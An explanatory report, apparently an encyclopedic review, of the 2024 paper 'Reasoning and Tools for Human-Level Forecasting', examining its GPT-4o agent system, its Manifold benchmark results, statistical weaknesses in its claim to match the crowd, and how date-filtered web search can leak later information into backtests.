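# "Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting" (Hsieh, Fu and Chen, 2024) and the later scrutiny of its claims

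## What did the paper build, and what did it claim?

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events by weighing evidence and experience. Statistical forecasting instead fits a model to a long run of data, and does well when conditions are stable. Someone predicting whether the US Senate will confirm a particular judge by the end of the month doesn't have the decades of measurements a meteorologist has, and must combine what usually happens in such cases with what the news suggests about this one. Governments and companies make decisions based on judgmental forecasts, and since the early 2020s researchers have been testing whether language models can produce them too.

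*Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, by Hsieh, Fu and Chen of UC Berkeley (August 2024), describes a system called Reasoning and Tools for Forecasting (RTF). It has several copies of OpenAI's model GPT-4o search the web, reason in writing about the results and return a probability. On 201 questions from the prediction market Manifold, RTF scored about as well as the site's human traders, and slightly better on some measures. Hsieh, Fu and Chen took this as a sign that language models with the right tools "can indeed think and adapt like humans".

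### Crowds, scores and cutoffs

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out one unit if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. When a share trades at 0.30, a trader who puts the chance at 50% has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. The price therefore works as a crowd forecast, a single probability that combines many people's views. On Manifold, users bet play money against an automated market maker, a program that adjusts the price after every bet. Crowd forecasts are hard to beat because errors that different people make in different directions partly cancel out. Hsieh and colleagues cite an analysis by Metaculus, another forecasting site, as showing that the crowd consistently does better than top individual forecasters.

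The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes. For n questions, where f is the forecast for a question and o is its outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no):

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. One question in the RTF test asked whether the Senate would confirm Adeel Mangi, a judicial nominee, before 1 May 2024. The Senate did not, so a forecaster who gave confirmation a 20% chance would have scored (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the Senate had confirmed him, the same forecast would have scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a useful forecaster has to score below that.

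The Brier score rewards honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is p, a forecast of f has an expected score of p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is smallest when f equals p. That minimum is p(1 − p), so a forecaster who knew the chance was exactly 70% would still expect to score 0.21. Brier scores therefore depend heavily on how uncertain the questions are, and comparing scores from different sets of questions means little.

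Accuracy is a cruder measure. It is the share of questions on which the forecast fell on the correct side of 50%, so forecasts of 51% and 99% earn the same credit. Calibration measures how closely the forecast probabilities match how often events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Good calibration doesn't require much insight. A forecaster who knows only that 40% of Manifold questions resolve yes can be well calibrated by answering 40% every time, but those forecasts will be nearly useless.

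A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data is said to end, which is October 2023 for the version of GPT-4o in the paper. A question that resolved before then tests memory as much as foresight. In a live test, researchers record the forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. In a backtest, the outcomes are already known, and researchers try to limit the system to information from before a chosen date. Backtests are quick and inexpensive, but their results are less reliable if later information gets through.

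### How RTF arrives at a probability

RTF builds on the ReAct agent, in which a language model alternates written reasoning with actions. At step t, the model has a context c = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), which records its past observations (o), such as search results, and its past actions (a). The model writes a "thought" about this record, adds it to the context, and then picks its next action. The original ReAct agent could search Wikipedia, look something up on a page, or finish. RTF replaces Wikipedia with Google Search and adds a Python interpreter, so an agent can in principle run simulations as well as read the news.

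The agents form a two-level hierarchy. A high-level agent receives the question, along with any background, the resolution criteria and the closing date. It plans the forecast and does the abstract reasoning. When it needs a fact or a calculation, it calls a low-level agent as it would any other tool. The low-level agent is itself a ReAct agent wrapped around an interface such as Google's. It writes the query, reads the response, retries if the call fails, and returns the result. The high-level agent adds the result to its context and either requests more information or gives its final forecast.

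Hsieh and colleagues give practical reasons for this division of labour. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text in its context. When the researchers tried a single agent, it used up that space on the technical descriptions of the search and programming interfaces and failed to make the calls or do the reasoning. It also often ran into time-outs or rate limits on complex questions. More calls succeeded when each interface had its own agent, because that agent could correct its own mistakes. The researchers call these trials an ablation study, meaning a test of what happens when a component is removed, but they report no forecasting scores for the reduced versions. The trials therefore make a decent engineering case for the hierarchy but don't show how much it improves the forecasts.

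The high-level agent's instructions contain four pieces of forecasting advice:

- If recent data on the quantity in question exists, assume that it will stay where it is or continue its present trend, and remember that such approximations break down over longer periods.
- Estimate a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, even for unlikely events that have never happened.
- Reach the estimate in several independent ways, ask why the answers differ if they are far apart, and combine them with a weighted mean, a trimmed mean or a median.
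- Where the data plausibly follows a standard distribution (normal, log-normal, power law or Poisson), use what is known about that distribution.

All of this is standard good practice for human forecasters. It is harder to tell whether the agents followed it. The paper prints only one run in full, on the price of the cryptocurrency ether, and that run contains two searches and no call to Python.

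The search tool returns only snippets, the few lines of text that Google shows beneath each result. By contrast, a typical ReAct agent in *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, a 2026 paper from the company FutureSearch, looked at 50 to 300 snippets and read 5 to 20 full pages for one forecast. In *The Power of Simplicity in LLM-Based Event Forecasting*, Zhang, Abbood and colleagues (2025) accept that agents of this type improve event forecasts, but point out that they make each prediction more expensive and the information behind it harder to trace. A hierarchy presumably makes tracing harder still, since the high-level agent works from what another agent has passed up to it.

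Finally, RTF runs three times on each question and takes the mean or median of the three probabilities, much as one might combine forecasts from a human crowd. Earlier work had combined as many as 36 model forecasts, but Hsieh and colleagues argue that a few well-calibrated agents are enough and cost less.

Hsieh and colleagues also departed from earlier work by using the language model without further training. A few months earlier, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), also at Berkeley, had described a system that searches for relevant information, generates forecasts and aggregates them in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Their approach used fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of the task, and "scratchpad" prompts, which lay out a format for the model's working. Hsieh and colleagues considered fine-tuning costly and scratchpads laborious.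 They also wanted a method that would work at least as well with a newer model or a different set of questions. Fine-tuning fits badly with that aim because it must be repeated for every new model.

Plain chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model reasons step by step without tools, also avoids these costs. Hsieh, Fu and Chen object that the model can reason only from its training data, and so tends to invent facts or dwell on irrelevant ones.

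### The test on Manifold

On 15 April 2024, Hsieh, Fu and Chen collected open questions from Manifold along with their market prices, which served as the crowd forecast. Many questions on the site are jokes or private matters, so they instructed GPT-4 to remove anything that wasn't a yes-or-no question about an event in the outside world. The prompt gives "Will I finish my homework tonight?" as an example of a question to remove. A question on whether one school chemistry course is harder than a physics course, which has no objective answer, was also excluded.

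The final set had 201 questions. GPT-3.5 sorted them into nine categories:

| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Economics and business | 68 |
| Politics and governance | 34 |
| Science and technology | 29 |
| Arts and recreation | 29 |
| Sports | 16 |
| Security and defence | 13 |
| Healthcare and biology | 5 |
| Environment and energy | 4 |
| Social sciences | 3 |

Besides the Senate vote and the price of ether, the paper's example questions include whether Congress would pass a bill banning TikTok by 30 April, whether the film *Challengers* would receive an audience grade of B+ or above, and whether police would arrest more than ten pro-Palestinian student protesters at New York University by the end of the month. All of them are short-range questions on topics in the news, though the exact range is unclear. Hsieh and colleagues write in the main text that they gathered questions resolving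 within the next two weeks, but the window in the appendix runs from 16 April to 15 May, about twice as long.

There is another mismatch in the temperature settings. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, which affects how much three runs on the same question will differ. The main text gives a temperature of 0.1 for the high-level agent and 0 for the low-level agents, while the appendix gives 0.5 for the GPT models in all experiments. Neither mismatch is damaging by itself, but anyone trying to repeat the work would have to guess.

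Although the authors collected the questions while they were still open, the test was a backtest. OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, when even the longer window was nearly over. To keep the agents from finding the answers, the authors restricted Google to results from before 15 April. Google's date filter can let later text through, as a reader showed in a comment on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a LessWrong post announcing a different forecasting system. The authors also checked whether the agents' searches had returned Manifold's own prices, and found no case of it.

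Hsieh, Fu and Chen compared RTF with other AI methods as well as with the crowd. They rebuilt the system of Halawi and colleagues using GPT-4o. They also gave their own prompt to GPT-4o, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 3 without any tools, and combined those four models' answers into an ensemble. If a model refused to give a number for a question, they dropped that question for every method. RTF took about 2.5 hours to run, compared with 6 hours for the rebuilt system and roughly one hour for each of the simple baselines.

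### What the authors reported

The calibration index in the last column of the results measures how far forecasts differ from observed frequencies. Hsieh, Fu and Chen sorted each method's forecasts from lowest to highest and split them into five equal bins of about 40 questions. For each bin, they squared the difference between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. They then averaged these squares, weighting each bin by its size. A perfect score is zero. If a bin's average forecast were 70% but only 60% of the events happened, its squared difference would be 0.01.

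| Method | Brier score (lower is better) | Accuracy | Calibration index (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold crowd | 0.172 | 73.8% | 0.0101 |
| RTF, median of three runs | 0.169 | 72.4% | 0.0137 |
| RTF, mean of three runs | 0.170 | 73.9% | 0.0129 |
| RTF, single run | 0.180 | 71.6% | 0.0164 |
| Halawi and colleagues' system, rebuilt with GPT-4o | 0.177 | 68.7% | not given |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.210 | 65.5% | 0.0194 |
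| Four models without tools, mean | 0.218 | 62.9% | not given |
| Four models without tools, median | 0.228 | 61.3% | not given |
| Llama 3 alone | 0.256 | 56.2% | 0.0301 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.261 | 53.5% | 0.0298 |
| GPT-4 alone | 0.265 | 54.8% | 0.0290 |

The claim that RTF matched people rests on the first three rows. Hsieh and colleagues describe its Brier score as comparable to the crowd's (0.169 against 0.172) and its accuracy as superior (73.9% against 73.8%). Both leads are tiny. The Brier score is from the median of the three runs, while the accuracy is from the mean, and the median's accuracy was below the crowd's.

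The crowd was still better calibrated than RTF, scoring 0.0101 against 0.0129 for the mean of three RTF runs (lower is better). The square root of each score gives the forecasts' error in a typical bin, which was about 10 percentage points for the crowd, 11 for RTF and 14 for GPT-4o.

The gap between RTF and GPT-4o alone is much larger. A single RTF run improved the Brier score from 0.210 to 0.180, and combining three runs brought it down to 0.169. Much of the first improvement could come from reading the news, since GPT-4o alone had no search tool and its information ended six months before the questions began, though the paper more or less credits better reasoning. The rebuilt system of Halawi and colleagues is a better comparison because it also retrieves information. Its Brier score of 0.177 was slightly better than that of a single RTF run and slightly worse than that of three runs combined.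 Its accuracy was lower than RTF's in every version.

Hsieh, Fu and Chen also report that RTF's three runs agreed with one another more closely than the models without tools did. The standard deviation within the ensemble was 0.092 for RTF and 0.150 for the others, which they interpret as a sign of consistency. The comparison is uneven because RTF's ensemble is one model run three times, while the other is four different models, three of which did worse than a constant answer of 50%. One would expect those four to disagree more, with or without ReAct.

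Hsieh and colleagues note as limitations that they took their questions from a popular market rather than from specialised fields, and that they tested only yes-or-no outcomes.

### Versions, venues and the promised code

Hsieh and colleagues posted the paper as a preprint in August 2024. They posted a second version on 31 October, with the same scores and one new limitation, concerning the search snippets. In November they published the paper in the proceedings of the Workshop on the Future of Event Detection in Miami. The lecture site Underline lists the talk, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting*, under EMNLP 2024, a large conference on language processing, and dates it 15 November. Hsieh and colleagues also took the work to a workshop at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, under the title *Reasoning and Tools for Forecasting*. That title omits "Human-Level",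 but the abstract still includes the sentence about thinking and adapting like humans.

In its appendix, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* promised the release of its full prompt, code and dataset, but there is no sign that this happened. As of July 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, showed no linked dataset, model or demonstration. In the ACL Anthology, which archives the workshop proceedings, the page for first author Elvis Hsieh links to code for an earlier project but not for RTF, whose entry has the placeholder "enter abstract here" instead of an abstract. A copy may exist somewhere less obvious. Without one, outsiders have only five of the 201 questions and one complete run of the system, so they can't recompute the scores or inspect what the searches returned.

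## Do the scores show that it forecast as well as people?

Without the individual forecasts, nobody outside the project can work out exactly how much of RTF's lead over the Manifold crowd was luck, but the published averages allow some rough checks. The calculations below are original to this report and rely on the reported figures being accurate.

### How small a lead can 201 questions detect?

RTF's best Brier score was 0.169 and the crowd's was 0.172. Hsieh and colleagues give no confidence interval for the difference of 0.003. Over 201 questions, it adds up to about 0.6 of squared error, which could come from a single question. For example, if the crowd gave an event a 20% chance, RTF gave it 80% and the event happened, the crowd's squared error would be 0.64 and RTF's would be 0.04. If the event didn't happen, the two errors would be swapped.

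The usual way to judge such a lead is to compare it with its standard error, which is roughly how far the average difference in squared error would move by chance from one set of questions to another. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences on individual questions, divided by the square root of the number of questions. Hsieh and colleagues don't report that standard deviation. As an illustration, suppose it was 0.15, about what one would expect if RTF and the crowd typically disagreed by 15 percentage points. The standard error would be 0.15/√201, or about 0.011, more than three times the lead. A 95% confidence interval would run from RTF being 0.024 better than the crowd to 0.018 worse. The test would need about 10,000 questions for a lead of 0.003 to equal two standard errors.

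The true standard deviation could be smaller. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, a 2023 analysis of 64 questions that appeared on both sites, found that the crowds' Brier scores differed by 0.023, with a p-value of 0.000132. Those figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.045 per question, which would still put the standard error over 201 questions slightly above 0.003. For RTF, 0.045 is probably too low, because the analysis averaged each crowd's score over the life of a question, which smooths out brief errors, and because two human crowds presumably agree with each other more than either does with an AI system.

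These estimates also treat the questions as independent. But all 201 were due to resolve within about a month, and a third were about economics and business, so one slump in cryptocurrency prices could decide several at once. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster can do very well on linked questions by guessing right about their common cause. They recommend testing over several separate periods, whereas Hsieh and colleagues tested over only one.

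So the scores show neither that RTF was better than the crowd nor that it was equally good. Almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable on ten questions, so failing to find a difference doesn't show that they are equally skilled. To show that two forecasters are about equal, researchers have to decide in advance what size of gap is too small to matter, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. In the illustration, the interval includes RTF being 0.018 worse, and Halawi and colleagues counted gaps above 0.02 as large. Narrowing the interval to 0.01 either side would take about 900 questions.

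The test was big enough to detect large differences. GPT-4o without tools scored 0.041 worse than RTF's median, or almost four standard errors on the same assumption, which is good evidence that the complete system beat the bare model. The evidence that RTF beat the rebuilt system of Halawi and colleagues is much weaker, because RTF led it by only 0.008. Hsieh and colleagues nevertheless write that RTF "significantly improves" on both, without reporting a significance test.

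The same caution applies to the crowd's lead in calibration. Its calibration index was better than RTF's mean by 0.0028, which is about how much such an index would be expected to vary by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with a Brier score near 0.17 would be expected to have an index of about 0.004 on this test, because the share of events that happen in a bin of 40 questions rarely matches the forecast exactly.

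### The accuracy figures don't fit 201 questions

RTF's reported accuracy was 73.9% and the crowd's was 73.8%. With 201 questions, each question is worth 0.50 percentage points, so the gap is a fifth of a question. Neither figure matches a whole number of correct answers, since 148 correct gives 73.6% and 149 gives 74.1%. Only three of the eleven accuracy figures in the paper's results match a count out of 201, about as many as would match by chance.

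Dropping some questions can't explain the two figures, 73.8% and 73.9%, if both forecasters answered the same set. Different scores on the same set differ by at least one correct answer, and scores that round to these figures are less than 0.2 percentage points apart. One answer changes a score by so little only if the set has more than 500 questions.

The figures must therefore be averages over several runs or scores on different sets of questions, unless one of them is an error. The paper doesn't say which. Averaging over runs could explain RTF's figure but not the crowd's, because the crowd had only one price per question. Different sets would fit, since 144 correct answers out of 195 is 73.8% and 147 out of 199 is 73.9%. But the paper's rule was to drop a refused question for every method, which should have kept the sets identical.

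This may just be careless record-keeping, but it matters because the Brier lead is so small. If the crowd's set included one extra question on which it had given a 20% chance to an event that happened, that question alone would have raised its Brier score by more than 0.002.

The paper's headline leads also use the median of RTF's runs for the Brier score but the mean for accuracy, so no single version of the system produced both figures. With the mean for both, RTF would still have led, by 0.002 on the Brier score and 0.1 percentage points on accuracy. With the median for both, it would have been 1.4 points behind on accuracy, or nearly three questions. Choosing the better version for each measure therefore made RTF look only slightly better.

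Even a clear lead in accuracy would have meant little. Paleka and colleagues list the RTF paper among those that report accuracy, and object that accuracy doesn't reward honest probabilities. They accept it as a sanity check but never as the main measure for yes-or-no questions. They recommend reporting at least the Brier score, calibration and the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more severely. Of these, Hsieh and colleagues report the Brier score and calibration. They don't report how many of the questions resolved "no", so readers can't tell how accurate someone would have been by answering "no" every time.

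### How strong was the crowd?

In September 2024 FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, published a critique of four papers on AI forecasting, including this one, on the forum LessWrong. The company discloses a conflict of interest at the start, because much of its own work would be obsolete if simple programs built around language models could forecast better than people. That is a reason to check its arguments carefully, though most rest on facts that anyone can look up.

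FutureSearch calls an AI forecaster human-level if it consistently matches the crowd on a high-quality platform, over a large enough random sample of questions. The RTF test doesn't meet this standard, whatever its scores, because Hsieh and colleagues ran it over one short period, chose questions for their early closing dates, and used too few to measure a small gap between RTF and the crowd.

It is harder to tell whether Manifold counts as a high-quality platform. FutureSearch argues that choosing markets due to close within two weeks probably meant that many had little trading, which made the crowd easier to beat. The paper gives no trading volumes or numbers of traders. Hsieh and colleagues call their questions popular, and some published examples, such as the TikTok ban, were in the news. But the filters they describe concern the content of the questions, not how many people bet on them.

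Later figures make the suspicion plausible. Paleka and colleagues found that more than half of the Manifold questions resolving in each month of the second half of 2024 had fewer than 12 forecasters. Questions that resolved quickly were especially likely to have few forecasters. Their count includes personal questions, such as whether someone will lift weights today, which Hsieh and colleagues would have removed, so the typical market in the RTF test probably had more forecasters.

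Even if the traders in a thin market are well informed, a single bet can push the price away from what most of them believe. Hsieh and colleagues used one price per question, taken on one day. Random noise in a forecast raises its expected Brier score by the variance of the noise. If the prices were typically off by 5.5 percentage points for reasons unrelated to the outcome, the crowd's score would rise by 0.055², or about 0.003, which is as large as RTF's entire lead.

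FutureSearch cites a 2023 comparison, *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, as evidence that Manifold is a weak baseline. Metaculus had the better Brier score, 0.084 against 0.107, and was ahead on 48 of the 64 questions. The comparison's author worked for Metaculus at the time and thanks Lawrence Phillips, who later co-wrote the critique, for feedback. The questions weren't a random sample, because someone had chosen which ones to copy from Metaculus to Manifold according to personal preference. They also had far more forecasters on Metaculus. One user guessed in the comments that some of the Manifold markets had attracted fewer than ten trades and were obviously mispriced. The comparison is therefore good evidence that thinly traded Manifold markets are a weak baseline, but weaker evidence that busy ones are.

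Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) compares busier Manifold markets with other forecasters. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, asked readers for probabilities on 50 questions about the coming year, and Manifold opened a market on each, with about 150 participants on average. Manifold's forecasts would have placed in the 89th percentile of the contest, compared with the 99.5th for Metaculus and the 95th for a plain average of all the entrants. Alexander called this surprisingly bad for a method that combines many people's views, but the median of the 56 superforecasters who entered was only in the 70th percentile. A well-traded Manifold market therefore seems to forecast better than most individuals and worse than the best crowds, though these questions ran for a year and the ranking may not hold for markets with two weeks left.

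Hsieh and colleagues defend their baseline by citing a Metaculus analysis, *Wisdom of the Crowd vs the Best of the Best of the Best*, but it is a poor fit. It compared the full Metaculus crowd with groups of its 5 to 30 best members, not with individuals, and used only questions with at least 50 forecasters. Its author cautioned that the results might look very different on other platforms. Who is in a crowd can matter more than how their forecasts are combined. In the experiments behind *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), crowds of elite forecasters beat ordinary crowds three times their size, and that advantage was substantially larger than the difference between prediction markets and polls.

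### Is beating the crowd too much to ask?

One reader of the critique objected that a crowd forecast is an unfairly high bar because it is routinely superhuman. FutureSearch agreed that the bar is high but gave two reasons for keeping it. First, a few keen and clever people perform at roughly that level, so a system shouldn't be called superhuman for meeting a much lower standard. Second, the papers had claimed to match or beat the crowd.

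It is fair to judge Hsieh and colleagues by the crowd they chose, but an AI forecaster could be clearly worse than the Metaculus crowd and still better than nearly everyone in it. In 2024, FutureSearch thought that autonomous AI forecasters could already be better than average, or even experienced, human forecasters, but were very unlikely to come close to the crowd or to the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters. "Human-level" could refer to any of these standards, and RTF could plausibly have met the lower ones. The test can't confirm that it did, because the paper contains no scores for individual people.

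Another commenter noted that the Metaculus crowd does well partly because it gives more weight to recent forecasts. A system that reads today's news may have an advantage over a crowd whose members last checked the question a week ago, even if its judgment is no better. RTF would have the same kind of advantage over a quiet market with stale prices.

### What do the reduced versions show?

Hsieh and colleagues credit the system's good score to its design. They say their ablation study showed that each component was necessary, but they give no scores for it. Without ReAct's guidance, they write, the system misused its tools and followed misguided lines of reasoning. When a single agent replaced the hierarchy, it broke down. This doesn't show that the hierarchy improves judgment, since a shorter description of the tools might have kept the single agent running.

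The closest the paper comes to a numerical ablation is a comparison between one RTF run (0.180) and GPT-4o alone (0.210). But GPT-4o alone lacked the search tool, the ReAct loop, the hierarchy and Python, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The obvious missing test is to give GPT-4o the same search snippets in a single prompt. If it then scored about 0.180, the improvement would be due to the news in those snippets.

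The one complete run in the paper is a reason to suspect as much. The agent had to forecast whether ether would close above $3,700 on 30 April. After two searches returned scattered prices, it assumed a base rate of 30%, raised it to 35% for recent trends, estimated 40% from volatility and averaged the three to get 35%. FutureSearch objects that the system invented the base rate and the numerical simulations, but the agent didn't claim to have run a simulation. It said that it lacked precise modelling tools, although RTF is supposed to include Python. GPT-4o alone did something similar on the same question, assuming how many days ether had closed above the threshold in each year. FutureSearch thinks it unlikely that a system reasoning like this could outperform even half-decent human forecasters. One run isn't enough to establish that, and 35% was a tolerable forecast for an event that didn't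 happen, but the run is poor support for the claim that the system thinks like a human.

The authors' conclusion about ensembles is also doubtful. They observe that combining three RTF runs improved the score, whereas combining four models without tools gave 0.218, worse than GPT-4o's 0.210. From this they infer that ensembles help only when each member is already well calibrated. For any one question, however, with forecasts fᵢ, their mean f̄ and the outcome o:

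average of (fᵢ − o)² = (f̄ − o)² + variance of the fᵢ

The mean forecast can never score worse than the individual forecasts do on average, and it gains more when they disagree more. The four models scored 0.248 on average and their ensemble scored 0.218, a gain of 0.030. RTF gained 0.010 from taking the mean. The authors compared the four-model ensemble with the best of the four models instead of with their average score.

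Hsieh, Fu and Chen don't appear to have replied publicly to the critique. Two months after it, Hsieh and colleagues published a workshop paper that adds details such as the full prompt for filtering questions. The paper doesn't add scores for the reduced versions or confidence intervals, and it doesn't mention FutureSearch.

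## Could the system have seen what happened later?

RTF's test against the Manifold crowd was fair only if both had the same information. The traders' prices came from 15 April 2024 and couldn't reflect anything later. RTF made its forecasts afterwards, with only Google's date limit to stop its agents from reading about the following weeks. Its lead was so small that leaks on a handful of questions could account for all of it.

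### When did RTF make its forecasts?

Every RTF agent ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced in *Hello GPT‑4o* on 13 May 2024, four weeks after the date of the crowd's prices. If the questions closed within two weeks, the last closed by 29 April, and even the longer window in the paper's appendix had only two days left when the model was announced. Unless Hsieh, Fu and Chen had early access to GPT-4o, which nothing in the paper suggests, they ran their forecasts after nearly all the events had been decided. The same is true of their rebuilt version of Halawi and colleagues' system, which also used GPT-4o and retrieved information.

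FutureSearch raised this objection in its critique, noting that the paper compared market prices from 15 April with model forecasts made on an unspecified later date. This is acceptable in a backtest, but it makes the comparison depend heavily on the date limit. Hsieh and colleagues checked the search results for market prices but don't report checking for later news.

### How does later information get past a date limit?

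A date filter relies on the date attached to a page, and publishers often change pages without changing their dates. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google's filter let through a missile database dated 2017, whose editors had kept adding launches through 2023. Some dates are also wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January but highlighted the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

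The page around an article can also change while the article stays the same. For the North Korean question, El Lahib and colleagues found a 2016 article beside a list of related stories, one of which reported a launch in December 2023. Financial pages are especially prone to this. A copy of CoinDesk's *First Mover Americas* (2024), dated 28 May 2024, has a headline about bitcoin falling below $68,000 and a ticker showing its price as $107,610.71. RTF's agents saw only search snippets, which have less room for stray text than whole pages. But Google takes snippets from its indexed copy of a page, which can be much newer than the page's stated date.

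A page can reveal that an event didn't happen by not mentioning it. El Lahib and colleagues asked about a war between the US and Iran by 2024, with a cutoff in 2021, and the filter returned a timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and included no war. Similarly, a page about Adeel Mangi's nomination, updated in June 2024 with no mention of a Senate confirmation, would have given RTF strong evidence that he had not been confirmed by then.

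Search ranking is harder to fix, because when a user asks Google for old pages, today's algorithm still selects and orders them, and it may favour pages that later became important. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, although the date had no strong link with politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. When they searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results. They treat such cases as strong hints of leakage rather than proof, because they can't see why Google ranked the pages as it did. Their examples all come from their own searches, and they didn't measure leakage on RTF's questions.

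The choice of questions can also reveal answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 asks whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who knows that the question has already resolved can deduce that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved before their deadlines in this way. RTF's questions would have the same flaw if Hsieh and colleagues selected them by the date they actually resolved, but not if they used the scheduled closing date. The paper's wording is consistent with either method, although the published examples have deadlines inside the window. To exploit the flaw, an agent would also have to realise that it was in a backtest, and the agent in the one complete run shows no sign of that.

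A system may also find other people's forecasts and copy them. A market price from 15 April wouldn't be temporal leakage, but copying it would make a comparison with the market circular. Hsieh and colleagues don't explain how they checked for market prices, and they don't mention looking for bookmakers' odds in sports reports, which a system could use in much the same way.

GPT-4o's own memory is a minor concern here. Its stated knowledge cutoff was October 2023, but Paleka and colleagues got a version of it to describe a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 by telling it that its cutoff was in November. They concede that the answer may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing the visit in October. Hsieh and colleagues also checked the cutoff by asking GPT-4o who had been appointed Governor-General of Australia in 2024, and its reply only stated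 its cutoff. This isn't conclusive, because the model in the Biden–Xi example also answered that it had no knowledge until it was given the hint. But even if the stated cutoff was wrong by a month or two, there would still be a long gap before mid-April. GPT-4o also had the same memory when it worked without tools, and it scored a mediocre 0.210.

### What did an audit of Google's filter find?

El Lahib and colleagues cite the RTF paper among those that relied on date limits of this kind, and measured how often the limits fail. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries for each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They ran the queries through Google with its "before:" filter set to the day the question opened, and collected 38,879 pages, about 100 per question.

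OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b then rated every page from 0 to 4. A 3 meant that the page contained later information that settled part of the question or allowed a strong inference about the outcome, and a 4 meant that the page gave the answer. To check the ratings, two people labelled 134 pages. The model's ratings matched theirs on 76% of these pages, counting 0 and 1 as the same, and most of its errors were by one step.

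For 71% of the questions, at least one page was rated 3 or 4, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, with 81% and 55%.

El Lahib and colleagues also tested how much the leaks would help a forecaster. They chose 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer, and had gpt-oss-120b forecast each of them with different sets of pages:

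| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no relevant later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages rated 3 or 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages rated 4 | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Using pages rated 3 or 4 cut the Brier score by more than half, and using only those rated 4 cut it slightly less. El Lahib and colleagues attribute the difference to corroboration, because the pages rated 3 gave the model context that kept it from giving too much weight to a single misleading or misread snippet.

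Subtracting these effects from RTF's result would be wrong. Google was known to have leaked on all 93 questions, and in the leaking conditions the model's input contained only leaking pages, whereas a real search would return a mix of leaking and clean ones. El Lahib and colleagues also used whole pages, about 100 per question, while RTF used snippets and searched twice in its one complete run. The chance that at least one result leaks rises with the number of results.

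The time since the cutoff also matters. About 42% of the pages in the audit had cutoffs between 2021 and 2023, so their publishers had years to update them. Later information appeared on 46% of the pages with 2021 cutoffs and 27% of those with 2025 cutoffs. The audit had no questions from 2024. Hsieh and colleagues posted their paper four months after their cutoff, so their pages had less time to change. But their questions closed so quickly that the answers were probably online before the first GPT-4o run.

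In the audit, strongly leaking pages improved the Brier score by 0.134 compared with clean ones. If leaks helped RTF by the same amount, five leaking questions out of 201 would produce its lead of 0.003 over the crowd, and about 45 would produce the gap of 0.030 between a single RTF run and GPT-4o alone. Leakage could therefore explain the tie with the crowd much more easily than the improvement over GPT-4o.

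### The ether question

In the paper's one complete run, on whether ether would close above $3,700 on 30 April 2024, RTF's forecast was 35% and GPT-4o's, without tools, was 10%. Ether ended the day at $3,014.19, according to *Coinbase Ethereum* (2024), a price series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data site. So RTF's squared error was about 0.12 (0.35²), and GPT-4o's was 0.01.

RTF did worse mainly because it never established the current price. The trading firm GSR (2024) listed ether at $3,144 on 15 April, so ether had to rise by 18% in 15 days. RTF's instructions recommend using standard distributions where they fit, and a log-normal model needs only that price and a volatility figure. In its price sheets, GSR gave ether's 90-day volatility as 53% a year in early March and 76% in late May. If the price has no trend, the model gives a chance of between 6% and 13% at those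 volatilities. GPT-4o's answer of 10% is within that range, although GPT-4o based it on made-up counts of past closing prices.

The run also contains what looks like a leak. What follows is an inference from published prices, and neither Hsieh and colleagues nor FutureSearch mention it. RTF's second search returned a jumble of text from several pages, and one fragment gives current prices for both bitcoin and ether. They are well above the prices on the cutoff date:

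| Date in 2024 | Bitcoin | Ether | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | $68,903 | $3,983 | GSR |
| 8 April | $72,049 | $3,647 | GSR |
| 15 April (search cutoff) | $64,277 | $3,144 | GSR |
| 24 May | $69,062 | $3,740 | The Block |
| 29 May | $67,712 | $3,782 | GSR |
| Undated fragment in RTF's search results | $68,466 | $3,843 | Hsieh and colleagues |

The figure for 24 May comes from The Block's *ETH sees modest gains following Ethereum ETF approvals* (2024). This page is an example of the problem, because it is now marked as updated in October 2026.

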